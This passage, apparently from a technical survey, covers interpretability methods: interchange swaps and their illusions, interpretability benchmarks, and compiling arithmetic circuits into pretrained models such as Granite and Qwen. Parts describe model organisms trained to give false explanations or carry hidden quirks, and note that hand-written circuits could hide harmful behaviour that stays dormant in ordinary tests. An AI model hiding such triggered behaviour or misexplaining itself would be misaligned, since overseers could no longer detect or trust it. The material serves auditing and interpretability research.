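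Makelov and colleagues found such a direction inside an MLP layer that earlier work considered almost irrelevant to the sentence-completion task. They expect the problem to be common in MLP layers because an MLP's hidden layer is wider than its output. In GPT-2-large, 5,120 hidden units feed a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions, so at least 3,840 directions of hidden activity have no effect on anything later, and many of these could supply the disconnected half.

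The result could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the variable and normally cancel out. The swap would then reveal a real mechanism by disrupting that cancellation. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange the variable.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it, so a search for illusions would reject good explanations too. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that these illusions are widespread, but a correct answer after a one-direction swap can still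 be misleading, as the arithmetic above shows.

Tracr-Injection is less exposed to this illusion than most targets, since its program variables lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think swaps are more reliable. But it may be unusually likely to create disconnected directions, because the algorithm loss rewards storing variables even when no later layer reads them. The illusion also requires the map's direction to include a dormant part. Training the map only to match states doesn't particularly favor such a part, but training it to produce the right answers after swaps does.

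### Several programs can fit the same network

Even a test without these faults may not identify a single program. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that researchers can align many different algorithms with the same network. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, several circuits can also implement the same algorithm, and several algorithms can describe the same circuit.

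The bracket task provides a simple case, if we leave out the negative counters. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the differences for square, round and curly brackets, and imagine a network that stores each as a number along its own direction. It answers "yes" if all three are 0. A second program could use running sums instead:

$$S_1 = d_1, \qquad S_2 = d_1 + d_2, \qquad S_3 = d_1 + d_2 + d_3,$$

and answer "yes" if all three sums are 0. The sums are all 0 exactly when the differences are, so the programs always agree. The sums are also linear functions of the differences, and the differences can be recovered from them. Any swap of $S_1$, $S_2$ or $S_3$ therefore gives the answer that the second program predicts. Both programs pass perfectly, with linear maps.

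This ambiguity is harmless, because a developer can calculate the number of open square brackets from either description. Ambiguity matters more in other cases, such as when a network might track the difference between the fractions of opening and closing brackets instead of the difference between their counts. Swapping in a value of 0 would have the same effect on either kind of network, because 0 means that the brackets balance in both. But on very long strings, a compiled checker runs out of table entries, while a network that compares fractions might keep working.

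Partial agreement is also ambiguous. If a network matches a carrying program on 95% of swaps, someone could write a longer program that also reproduces the other 5%. Geiger and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, the network then implements the longer program. They think the simpler one may still be the better explanation, since it lets us call the remaining cases errors and may predict more about new inputs. This is reasonable if the exceptions are rare and scattered, but if they all involve a carry through a 9, the simple program misses something important about how the network carries.

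Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend that researchers state what quantity they measured, what type of intervention they used, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For the bracket checker, swapping only the differences cannot show whether the network computed them from two separate counts or by adding and subtracting 1 at each bracket, but swapping the number of opening brackets could.

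Researchers can detect some differences between programs without swaps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares list-checking networks that follow six programs, four that sort the list and two that count. Its measure is close to 1 when linear maps between the networks' internal states cannot separate one program's networks from the other's. The measure averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method could therefore separate sorting from counting well, but it was less decisive between different sorting programs.

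### Swapped, averaged and zeroed states

The choice of replacement state can reverse a verdict. In InterpBench, the collection of small transformers trained to follow known programs, Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's output in three ways. They used its value on another input, its average over many inputs, or zeros. The table gives the share of outputs that changed, for components that are meant to run the program and for the others:

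| Program | Components | Swapped | Averaged | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | In the circuit | 0.71–0.99 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.82–0.98 |
| | Outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Fraction of tokens that are "x" | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.72–0.97 |
| | Outside it | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.43 |
| Detecting spam keywords | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
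| | Outside it | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.10 |

The bracket model appears to run only its program when component outputs are swapped or replaced with averages. But when outputs are set to zero instead, at least half of the components outside the circuit change 75% or more of the model's answers. In the spam detector, zeroing the components in the circuit changes no answers, while zeroing one that should be irrelevant changes up to 10% of them. In half of the 16 main models, at least one component outside the circuit has some effect when zeroed.

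Strict IIT, the method that produced these models, still lets components outside the circuit add a constant that later layers rely on. Swapping or averaging a component's output preserves this constant, but zeroing the output removes it. The spam result would have a similar explanation if zero were close to a state that the detector produces for most inputs, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this. They acknowledge that the zeroing results may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network in a state it never normally reaches.

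The result of averaging all the outside components at once is harder to dismiss. If they contributed only constants, averaging them would change nothing, but accuracy fell to 52.5% for the bracket program and to 0% for the fraction of x's, and ranged from 63.2% to 100% on the classification tasks. Some of the drop comes from a strict scoring rule, which counts a numerical output as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, the model for the fraction of x's scored 84.1%, but that is a generous margin for a number between 0 and 1. The outside components' contributions must therefore vary with the input, even though each component has little effect alone. Training for these 16 models swapped the outside components one at a time, which may have allowed small effects to add up.

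A similar gap could exist in Tracr-Injection. Its training swaps everything outside the program subspace with another example's state, so repeating that swap would test GPT-2 on an intervention it was trained on. Replacing that part of the residual stream with its average would be a more independent test. Setting it to zero would be less informative, because GPT-2 also needs it to produce ordinary English answers.

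### Can tools find a mechanism that researchers already know?

Automated tools could avoid some of these choices if they reliably found the right mechanism. Networks with known mechanisms make it possible to check. Gupta and colleagues used InterpBench to compare five methods that search a network for the connections responsible for a task:

- ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output.
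- Subnetwork probing learns which components to switch off, and a second version does the same for individual connections.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every connection's importance at once, and a variant with integrated gradients makes the estimate more accurate.

They scored each method by how well it ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing that switches off components ($p \approx 0.0004$). If we pick one score at random from each method, ACDC's is higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two methods. ACDC also beat plain edge attribution patching, by a wider margin, but its lead over the integrated-gradients variant was not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.10$). Its lead over the connection-level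 version of subnetwork probing was small, and the $p$-value of 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons.

The ranking may not carry over to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, perhaps because they trained the models until every swap gave the right answer. Small gradients could put gradient methods at a disadvantage. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, which is closer to how the models were trained. The models are also tiny, and each does only one task.

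In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested tools on 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned the copies to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the ten. A third of the copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation.

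GPT-5.1 then saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and tried to state the rule. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases. When the copy gave accurate explanations of its decisions, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When it didn't, methods that use gradients to estimate each input's influence raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Reading likely next words from the internal states, breaking those states into learned features, and tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that these less useful tools mostly picked up which information was present, not which information affected the decision.

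That is the difference between storing a bracket count and using it. But Pando tests less than is needed to show that a model runs an installed algorithm. The training used only answers and explanations, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models run decision trees internally. They know which inputs determine a model's output, but not the steps the model takes in between.

### Does distillation make a model harder to interpret?

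A tool's score may depend on how researchers made the test model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small language models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

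They then tried to discover the quirks with four tools. One was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. Another added the average difference between the trained and original models' states to see how the generated text changed. The other two translated that difference into likely words. Success varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the base model, and the ranking of training methods was not consistent for any tool. Models whose quirk had been mixed into a normal stage of training were often among the hardest to interpret.

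Szablewski and colleagues also distilled these models into 96 students, which were generally much harder to interpret than their teachers, even when the quirk was equally strong. A tool's failure to find a behaviour in a distilled model is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. Even if we know exactly what the teacher does, a tool may not find the same thing in the student.

This applies most directly to distillation that copies only answers. The students learned from text their teachers had written, and each had a different architecture from its teacher, so nothing in their training encouraged similar internal states. Tracr-Injection encourages similar internal states and also supplies a map for reading the variables. Its models may be easier to interpret than those students, and perhaps easier than any model that learned an algorithm by itself. If so, a tool that succeeds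 on them could still fail on an ordinary model.

Without that map, the program could be hard to find. In the main experiments, all four tools used differences between the trained and original models, mostly on text unrelated to the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which such tools did worse after researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Tracr-Injection also mixes in ordinary text, so a bracket program might leave few traces for these tools to detect, although nobody has tried them on a Tracr-Injection model.

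### When the measuring instrument fails

A negative result can also come from a measurement that could not have detected the mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six measurement failures from a study of how language models refuse requests. Each produced a plausible number without raising an error.

One test asked how much of a given direction lies within the small subspace that a model uses for moral content. At the token where OLMo-3-7B-Instruct settles whether to refuse, directions that were already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The upper limit for random directions with a similar spread was 0.557. A low score at that token therefore meant nothing, since even the known examples failed to stand out. The cause was that the model's states vary in very few directions there. Reblitz-Richardson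 measures this with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the principal directions. If the variance is equal in 20 directions and absent elsewhere, the ratio is 20. At the refusal token it was only 14.7, in a model with thousands of dimensions, so random directions drawn from the same few dimensions overlap a lot with almost anything.

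Other failures could easily affect a test of GPT-2. A swap gives erratic results if the model already assigns almost all its probability to one answer, because the output has little room to change. A measurement made after the model has determined its answer can miss what the answer depended on. Vergara-Browne and Soto's noise test has the same weakness. All six failures come from a single research programme, and each appeared in only one or two of its four models, so it is unclear how common they are. However, an easy remedy is to run the measurement first on a case where the right result is known.

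### Controls for the bracket checker

A convincing swap test of the distilled GPT-2 would first limit the alignment by using the linear map from distillation as it is, without adjusting it to improve the swap results. The test strings would also include combinations of values that were not used in distillation or in fitting any other map, such as a square difference of 2 with a round difference of −1. Each individual value would still need to appear in the training data, because a one-hot map cannot learn a value absent from its training data.

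The same test then needs to be run on other networks:

| Network | How to get the map | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| The compiled bracket checker | None needed | The test works: every swap should give the predicted answer |
| The plain fine-tuning baseline | Fit a linear map to the compiled model's states, with the network frozen | How much Tracr-Injection added |
| GPT-2-large with random weights | Fit a map in the same way | Whether the map can pass the test by itself |

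The baseline might fail only because it stores the variables somewhere this map does not cover. A second comparison could therefore train linear maps directly on swaps for all the GPT-2 networks. That would give the baseline the best chance of passing, and the random network's results would show how much of any improvement came from the map.

A wrong program that gives the right answer on every ordinary string is just as important. One such program could compute the negative counter directly from the brackets instead of from the running difference. Moving the first-round difference from the run on "((" into the run on ")(" separates the two programs, because only the correct one then outputs "yes".

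Another wrong program tests whether the map is too powerful. Let $b$ be 1 if the string balances and $v$ be 1 if its first bracket is square. The program computes

$$u = b \oplus v, \qquad \text{answer} = u \oplus v,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. The two uses of $v$ cancel, so the answer is always $b$. But if a swap changes $v$ after the program has computed $u$, the answer flips. On "[]()", for example, inserting the $v$ from "(())" should change "yes" to "no". No sensible bracket checker would do this. If a map makes GPT-2 agree with this program on new strings, the map is probably doing the computing, and a pass for the real program with a map of the same kind would mean little.

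The researcher can guard against dormant pathways by comparing the swapped states with states GPT-2 reaches without a swap. Setting the square-bracket difference in "[[()" to 0 should produce a state similar to those GPT-2 reaches on balanced strings. If the state lies far outside their range in a direction that later layers read, the swap may have changed the answer through a dormant pathway.

Half of the swaps should lead to "yes", so that a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error for one trained model is at most 1.6 percentage points, but variation between training runs could be larger, and Vergara-Browne and Soto trained each model only once. Suppose several distilled models agreed with the real program on 90% of the pairs where the real and wrong programs give different answers. If the baseline and random networks stayed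 near 50%, that would be good evidence that GPT-2 computes the negative counter from the difference. If the baseline reached 88%, it would be little evidence that Tracr-Injection made the difference.

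## Can the program be written into a pretrained model without training?

After distillation, it is hard to tell whether GPT-2 runs the program or only reproduces its outputs. Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by compiling the program into weights and inserting them directly into a language model. They then know from the construction how that part of the model works, but not how the rest does.

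### Attaching a compiled network

The simplest approach keeps the two networks separate. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, compiled rules such as subtraction into small transformers and attached them to pretrained language models. Both networks score candidates for the next token. The language model's scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ lie between 0 and 1. The compiled network's scores $c_1, \dots, c_m$ are 1 for its answer and 0 for everything else. The combined model outputs the candidate with the highest value in

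$$(p_1, \dots, p_n,\ \beta c_1, \dots, \beta c_m), \qquad \beta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The switch $\beta$ is 1 where the text requires the compiled rule and 0 elsewhere. For 364425 − 216582, a language model might write 148843, but the compiled network replaces this with the correct answer, 147843.

Adding a new rule takes little work. Weng and colleagues gave a language model 24 examples of Tracr code, had it write 20 candidate programs for a new rule, and kept those that handled a set of worked examples correctly.

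The language model could instead call ordinary code, which is exact and easier to write. Weng and colleagues reply that attached networks also work with models that cannot write code, need no outside interpreter, and add only 1–3% to the running time. They also compared their method with PAL, in which the language model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it. On word problems that mix addition and subtraction, three models averaged 22.2% with attached networks and 14.8% with PAL. Every score on this set is a multiple of one eighteenth, so the set may contain only 18 problems. If so, the three models together answered 12 of 54 correctly with attached networks and 8 of 54 with PAL. On addition alone, the averages were nearly equal, at 21.2% and 20.8%. Both methods calculate exactly, so most of the remaining errors probably came from setting up the wrong calculation.

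The reply is weaker now that most language models can write code. Attaching a network also doesn't show that a language model can run a program in its own layers, because the separate network runs the program. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* describes combining the program and the model more closely, by building memory, registers and a library of compiled algorithms into a transformer based on Llama 3.2 and then fine-tuning it.

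### Why Tracr's weights fail in modern models

In November 2026, Sah wrote arithmetic circuits into the layers of two pretrained models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Weights from Tracr would not work there, mainly because of normalisation. Before each layer, these models multiply the whole residual stream vector $h$ by

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 / D + \varepsilon}},$$

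where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. This factor can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers, so a stored 3 might reach one MLP as 0.06 and another as 15. A compiled MLP could normally check whether a count is above 2 by comparing it with 2.5, but no fixed threshold works if the scale is unknown. The MLPs also have no biases, so they have no constant of their own for the comparison.

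Sah stores a constant $r = 1$ in an extra dimension beside each value $x$. Normalisation multiplies both by $\lambda$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The MLP then has to divide one by the other, although each of its hidden units can only multiply two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(s) = s/(1 + e^{-s})$. A bank of such units at regularly spaced scales can do the division:

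$$\frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2} \sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}\big(-e^{k\Delta}\lambda r\big)\,\big(-e^{k\Delta}\lambda x\big) \approx \frac{x}{r}, \qquad \Delta = 0.55.$$

Changing $\lambda$ affects which units respond most strongly but barely changes their total response. If the bank covers the full range of scales, the spacing between units causes an error of less than 0.001%.

Position is another obstacle. Granite rotates the attention queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, rather than storing position numbers, so a head can only detect how far apart two tokens are. The circuit needs heads that read the token at an exact distance, such as three places back. With ordinary positive weights, a head that gives the intended distance a score of 1 gives other distances at least 0.61, so it also reads many wrong tokens. Sah makes some of the weights negative, which keeps the score at −0.355 or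 lower for every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens.

Qwen needs a different solution because 24 of its 32 layers use a running summary of the text instead of attention. The circuit moves information through short convolutions in 12 of those layers. Each convolution reaches up to three tokens back, and several in a row reach up to nine.

### Extra width for the circuit

Tracr-Injection trains GPT-2 to share its existing dimensions with the program. Without training, the program has no free space. When Sah cleared the least-used directions in Granite's residual stream and put the circuit there, the model got 97.5% of sums right, but its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

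The final design therefore widens the residual stream. Granite's stream grows from 2,560 dimensions to 3,700 and Qwen's from 2,560 to 5,115. The language weights read and write only the old dimensions, and the circuit uses only the new ones. The two parts still affect each other through normalisation, which now averages over both. If $d$ is the old width and $K$ the added width, multiplying the normalisation weights of the old dimensions by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$ corrects for the longer average. For Granite, this factor is about 0.83. The remaining relative change in the language model's signal is at most about

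$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{circuit}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{language}} \rVert^2},$$

which is small as long as the circuit's values are small. The correction is essential. Without it, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.7% to 57.5% in Granite and from 92.7% to 38.5% in Qwen.

### Handing control back after the answer

In Granite, the first 11 layers locate the two numbers and check the format, the next 19 calculate, and the last 10 write the answer. The circuit switches on at an equals sign that follows a supported calculation. It supports addition and subtraction of whole numbers with up to six digits, and multiplication when the two factors have at most seven digits in total. It stays off for decimals, brackets, currency signs and longer chains of operations.

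While the circuit is on, it adds a large amount to the score of each correct answer token. After the last answer token, it adds exactly zero, and the model picks the next word as usual. In 50 tests with a sum in the middle of a sentence, the text continued properly 98% of the time in Granite and every time in Qwen.

A correct answer can still disrupt the language model if it is written in unfamiliar tokens. Granite normally splits numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so 1245 becomes "1" and "245". An early version of the circuit wrote each digit as a separate token, and Granite's accuracy on 60 grade-school word problems fell from 68.3% to 36.7%. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite had solved without it but now got wrong. In one of them, the model treated 1245 as "1.2.4.5". The original Granite made the same mistake when Sah gave it the four digits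 as separate tokens, which shows that the tokens, not the added weights, caused the problem. Writing numbers in Granite's usual pieces raised accuracy to 70.0%.

### How accurate are the written circuits?

On 1,200 unseen sums with numbers of up to six digits, the circuit wrote the correct answer 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% of the time in Qwen. The language model sometimes adds more digits after the answer, so the number in the text is correct 97.08% of the time in Granite and 99.50% in Qwen.

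On the test that Sah used for LoRA fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, the grafted models, which have the circuit written in, scored much higher:

| Model | Original | LoRA | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 24.7% | 42.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 73.7% | 61.7% | 99.7% |

The LoRA run is a weak baseline because it made Qwen worse. Plain fine-tuning took GPT-2 to 99.7% on smaller sums, and better training would probably narrow the gap for Qwen too. Calling Python also gave the correct answer to every sum. Sah accepts that calling Python is simpler where possible, but argues for circuits where outside code is forbidden, or where pausing one text to run a program would delay others in the same batch.

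Sah fixed the language tests, and the largest acceptable loss on each, before running them. Both models passed all seven, including five sets of questions:

| Test | Questions | Granite, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1,319 | 73.2%, 74.2% | 75.6%, 76.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 75.2%, 75.3% | 92.5%, 92.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 1,000 | 27.7%, 27.6% | 42.8%, 42.6% |
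| LogiQA (logic) | 651 | 33.5%, 33.6% | 41.8%, 42.6% |
| PubMedQA (long medical texts) | 250 | 55.6%, 58.0% | 49.6%, 48.8% |

The other two tests covered the pooled results and the prediction of long software documents. The circuits also stayed off on all 10,400 prompts outside their range, which included news, code, dates and decimals. This is much broader evidence than Vergara-Browne and Soto give for GPT-2. The grafted models still don't behave exactly like the originals. When each model continued 80 prompts for 48 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, the grafted Granite matched the original word for word on only half of the prompts, and the grafted Qwen on 77.5%. Tiny numerical differences can change one word, and the rest of the text then diverges.

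### Processors, a story writer and edits written by AI

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes several other projects from 2026 that compiled more general machines into Qwen models. Qwenputer adds a 32-bit processor to Qwen3.5-4B as extra layers, and QwenPU extends it with a unit for vector calculations. qwenGPU adds a parallel processor to a smaller Qwen model, and qwenFS adds a file system. A processor can run any program that fits in its memory, but slowly. QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing model with 260,000 weights, but it needs about 25,000 host-model tokens for each character of the story.

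Chawla and Dhiman compiled a story writer directly, which reduced the tokens needed to one per character. They first trained a small network that uses only on/off neurons and small whole numbers, because the host's number format represents integers exactly only up to 256. They then placed it in 40 layers ahead of Qwen3.5-0.8B's own 24. In 300-character tests, the compiled version wrote exactly the same text as the small network. It predicts stories less well than the model on QwenPU, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 (lower is better). The combined file is 18.1 GB, which is very large for a host with 0.8 billion weights.

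The arithmetic circuit in Granite follows steps that a person chose, but the story writer learned its weights from data. Compilation guarantees that the host reproduces the behaviour of those weights exactly, even if no one can explain it.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, write the weight edits. It receives a trained network's weights $W$ and information $I$ about the new task, such as a rule or a few examples, and writes a program $p$ that computes new weights:

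$$W' = p(W, I).$$

One of the edited networks was a small transformer trained on SCAN commands. Its training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, and it got 0.0% of longer commands with "jump" right. The program moved the vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added output weights for the jump action. This changed 257 weights and raised accuracy on the longer commands to 99.8%, and the old commands still worked. Training on commands generated from the same rule reached 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights.

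The edit is easy to understand, but it depends on the network's learned method for combining words. WeightCode therefore connects a new part to an existing mechanism rather than installing a complete algorithm. All the edited networks are small and specialised, with at most about 12 million weights in the image models. The programs can be reused, however. Li and colleagues reran ten of them on five separately trained image networks and kept 83–110% of the original gains on average, while copying the finished edits to those networks kept almost none.

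### Direct writing compared with distillation

Writing a circuit gives much more certainty about the mechanism than distillation does. For versions that write one digit at a time, Sah traced all 14 errors in 2,400 sums by reading the circuits' internal values. In eight, the circuit was right but the language model then added digits, for example turning −83758 into −837580. Five were rounding errors in Granite's multiplications, which disappeared with more precise arithmetic. In the last, the circuit failed to switch on. Nobody can yet explain in this way why the distilled GPT-2 gets 5% of sums wrong.

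This certainty covers only the circuit. If a user types "888+-25=", the tokeniser joins the two signs, so the circuit stays off and the language model answers by whatever method it learned in pretraining. After four of the five rounding errors, Granite continued with text such as "42011? Let's compute", so its language weights apparently still hold a separate estimate of the answer. A written circuit can also contain mistakes, such as the long-carry failures in *Don't Train It, Write It*.

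Both methods preserve language ability well on the benchmarks tried so far. There is more reason to expect this of direct writing, because it keeps the circuit's weights separate and limits how much the language signal can change. Tracr-Injection changes all of GPT-2's weights but leaves the model the same size. Direct writing's circuits increase memory use by about 16% in Granite and 34% in Qwen, even in an efficient implementation that skips the zeros.

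Distillation needs a new training run for each program, but the same recipe should work on many architectures with few changes. Direct writing needs no training run, but most of the work is in adapting its basic components to each architecture. Once these are in place, Sah's compiler produces a six-digit arithmetic circuit in a few seconds. It also compiled a circuit for logical formulas such as "True AND NOT False OR True" in under a second, and both models then answered all 1,728 test prompts correctly. In Google's Gemma 4, the logic circuit failed at first because later layers reuse attention data from earlier ones. It worked after Sah moved it to earlier layers and rescaled its signals, but nobody has yet put the full arithmetic circuit into that model.

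A circuit written directly into the weights gives researchers a known answer for testing interpretability tools, but it is almost as tidy as a Tracr model, because it sits in separate dimensions and nearly all its weights are zero. A tool that finds it might only be detecting those unusual weights. Sah recommends scanning models for this kind of structure, because an attacker could use the same method to hide harmful behaviour that stays off during ordinary tests. The task is still somewhat harder than with a Tracr model, since the tool has to pick out the circuit from a working language model's other activity. The distilled GPT-2 is more realistic, because the program shares its dimensions and weights with language, but researchers can't be sure which answer a tool should find.

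Mixing the circuit's dimensions with the language model's would make the circuit look more natural. When Sah rotated them together by 30 degrees, both models stopped working, because normalisation also multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight. In principle, moving those weights into the next layer's matrices first would make the rotation harmless. Even then, the circuit and the language features would occupy perpendicular directions, whereas trained networks seem to store many of their features along overlapping ones.

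## Does an installed algorithm survive later training?

Developers usually keep fine-tuning a model on new tasks after it has learned one, and each update can change the weights that hold an installed program. If the model then fails a bracket test, it may have lost the program, or it may still run it but no longer use the result. The model may also pass the test because it has switched to a shortcut.

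In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied whether an installed algorithm survives later training. They used Tracr models, whose original computation they knew exactly.

### Retraining a compiled counter

Jain and colleagues took a compiled model that counts the a's in a string and trained it to count the b's. They took another that finds the fifth-largest letter in a list and trained it to find the letter at a different rank. Both models have three blocks, each with one attention head. Compiled weights are mostly zero, which makes training unstable, so they first added a little random noise to the weights. They then trained for 10,000 steps at four learning rates, from 0.1 down to 0.0001.

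Some of the new data contained a cue that made the old program useful. In a cued string, the number of b's differs from the number of a's by a fixed amount. If there is always one more b than a, for example, a model can count the a's and add 1 to get the right answer every time. In the ranking task, the cue fixes how far apart the old and new answers are in the alphabet. The share of cued strings in training ranged from 0% to 100%.

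The table gives accuracy on the new task for test strings without the cue:

| Learning rate | Counting b's, no cue in training | Counting b's, cue always present | New rank, no cue in training | New rank, cue always present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 0.2% | 52.6% | 14.4% |
| 0.001 | 27.2% | 2.2% | 28.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.0001 | 28.7% | 0.2% | 91.1% | 88.6% |

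When every training string had the cue, the counters learned to rely on it, scoring 94% to 100% on cued test strings and almost 0% on uncued ones. At higher learning rates, a few uncued training strings prevented this. At a rate of 0.01, the counter got 97.0% of uncued test strings right when 80% of the training strings had the cue, but only 39.3% when 90% did. At a rate of 0.001, it got 2.3% right even when half the training strings had no cue.

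These figures include no measure of variation between runs. In the published counting results, two rows for different learning rates have the same four numbers, which may be a copying error. Most of the differences in the table are too large for either problem to matter.

### A wrapper over the old program

Jain and colleagues describe the cued counters as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the old computation and $g$ is a small change to its output, which they call a wrapper. Here $f$ counts the a's and $g$ adds the fixed amount. The attention patterns fit this description, since the counting head kept attending to a's and attended very little to b's. But attention alone is weak evidence, because a head can attend to a letter without any later layer using the result.

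Pruning is a better test because it changes the network. If $\mathcal{L}_{old}$ is the loss on counting a's, setting a single weight $w_i$ to zero changes it to approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{old} - w_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{old}}{\partial w_i}.$$

Removing the weights with the largest product $w_i\,\partial \mathcal{L}_{old}/\partial w_i$ should therefore help the old task most. In counters trained on cued data, removing one weight raised accuracy on counting a's by more than 60%. The pruned model still gave many different answers, so it had not just settled on a common count. Choosing the weight with the old task's gradient gives the test some help, but removing one weight could hardly rebuild a lost counter.

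They also trained the counters to count a's again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. After the first retraining at a learning rate of 0.01, the old ability came back quickly, even at a rate of 0.0001. That rate had been too low to teach the compiled model to count b's without a cue (28.7% in the table), so reverse fine-tuning probably uncovered an existing counter.

The same thing happened in networks that had learned to count from examples. Jain and colleagues trained small transformers (about 3 million weights) on five kinds of question about strings from an artificial grammar. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, with a cue that made the number of b's one more than the number of a's. If counting b's had been rare in the original training, the models relied on the cue. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count a's, and a linear probe could still read the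 number of a's from the residual stream.

Reverse fine-tuning took 100 to 1,000 steps in models that had often counted b's in earlier training, and about 3,000 in those that had not. A comparison model trained only to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. For the models that took 3,000 steps, the pruning result is stronger evidence than this modest difference in steps.

A model can also still use a hidden ability when given another prompt. In one experiment, the original training used three markers to ask for a count, two of which were used only for a's. After fine-tuning with the third marker, the model could no longer count a's when prompted with that marker. It still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided it had practised counting b's often enough before fine-tuning. Training a model to give wrong answers on the old task did not remove the ability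 either, which returned about as fast as after ordinary fine-tuning.

Jain and colleagues' closest experiment to an ordinary language model used networks of 91 million weights that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these networks to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. After 30 steps of this retraining, between 44% and 88% of the networks' stories had a twist, compared with 31% for a model that had never seen one before. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. The training loss, which is less noisy, showed the same advantage.

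### When training changed the original computation

The counter did change when it was trained without a cue at a learning rate of 0.1. It counted b's perfectly, its attention no longer followed the compiled pattern, and reverse fine-tuning at a low learning rate could not restore the old count. At 0.01, the counter learned to read b's but also kept reading a's, so the old computation seems to have survived alongside the new one.

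The ranking model's accuracy on the new task did not rise steadily with the learning rate. Its first block sorts the letters, and its last block picks the letter at the required rank. Training at a rate of 0.0001 left the sorting step intact and changed only the picking step, and accuracy reached 91.1%. Rates of 0.001 and 0.01 damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was poor. A rate of 0.1 also damaged the sorting step, but the model scored 99.3%, so it had presumably learned another way to find the letter.

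The ranking model also relied little on the cue at the lowest rate, scoring 88.6% on uncued strings even though every training string contained the cue. Picking a different rank from a sorted list may be as small a change as adding a constant to the old answer. But to count b's, a model has to change what its head attends to, which is the first step of the program. How much of a program survives may therefore depend on which step the new task changes, though two programs are too few to establish this.

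A distilled GPT-2 could behave differently from a compiled model, which has many unused weights where training can add a wrapper without changing the program. In GPT-2, the program and language use the same weights. Learning rates from the compiled models do not carry over either. Jain and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum for those models, but a different optimiser, with rates from 0.0001 to 0.000001, for the small transformers trained on the artificial grammar.

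### Compiled fragments in a network that is still learning

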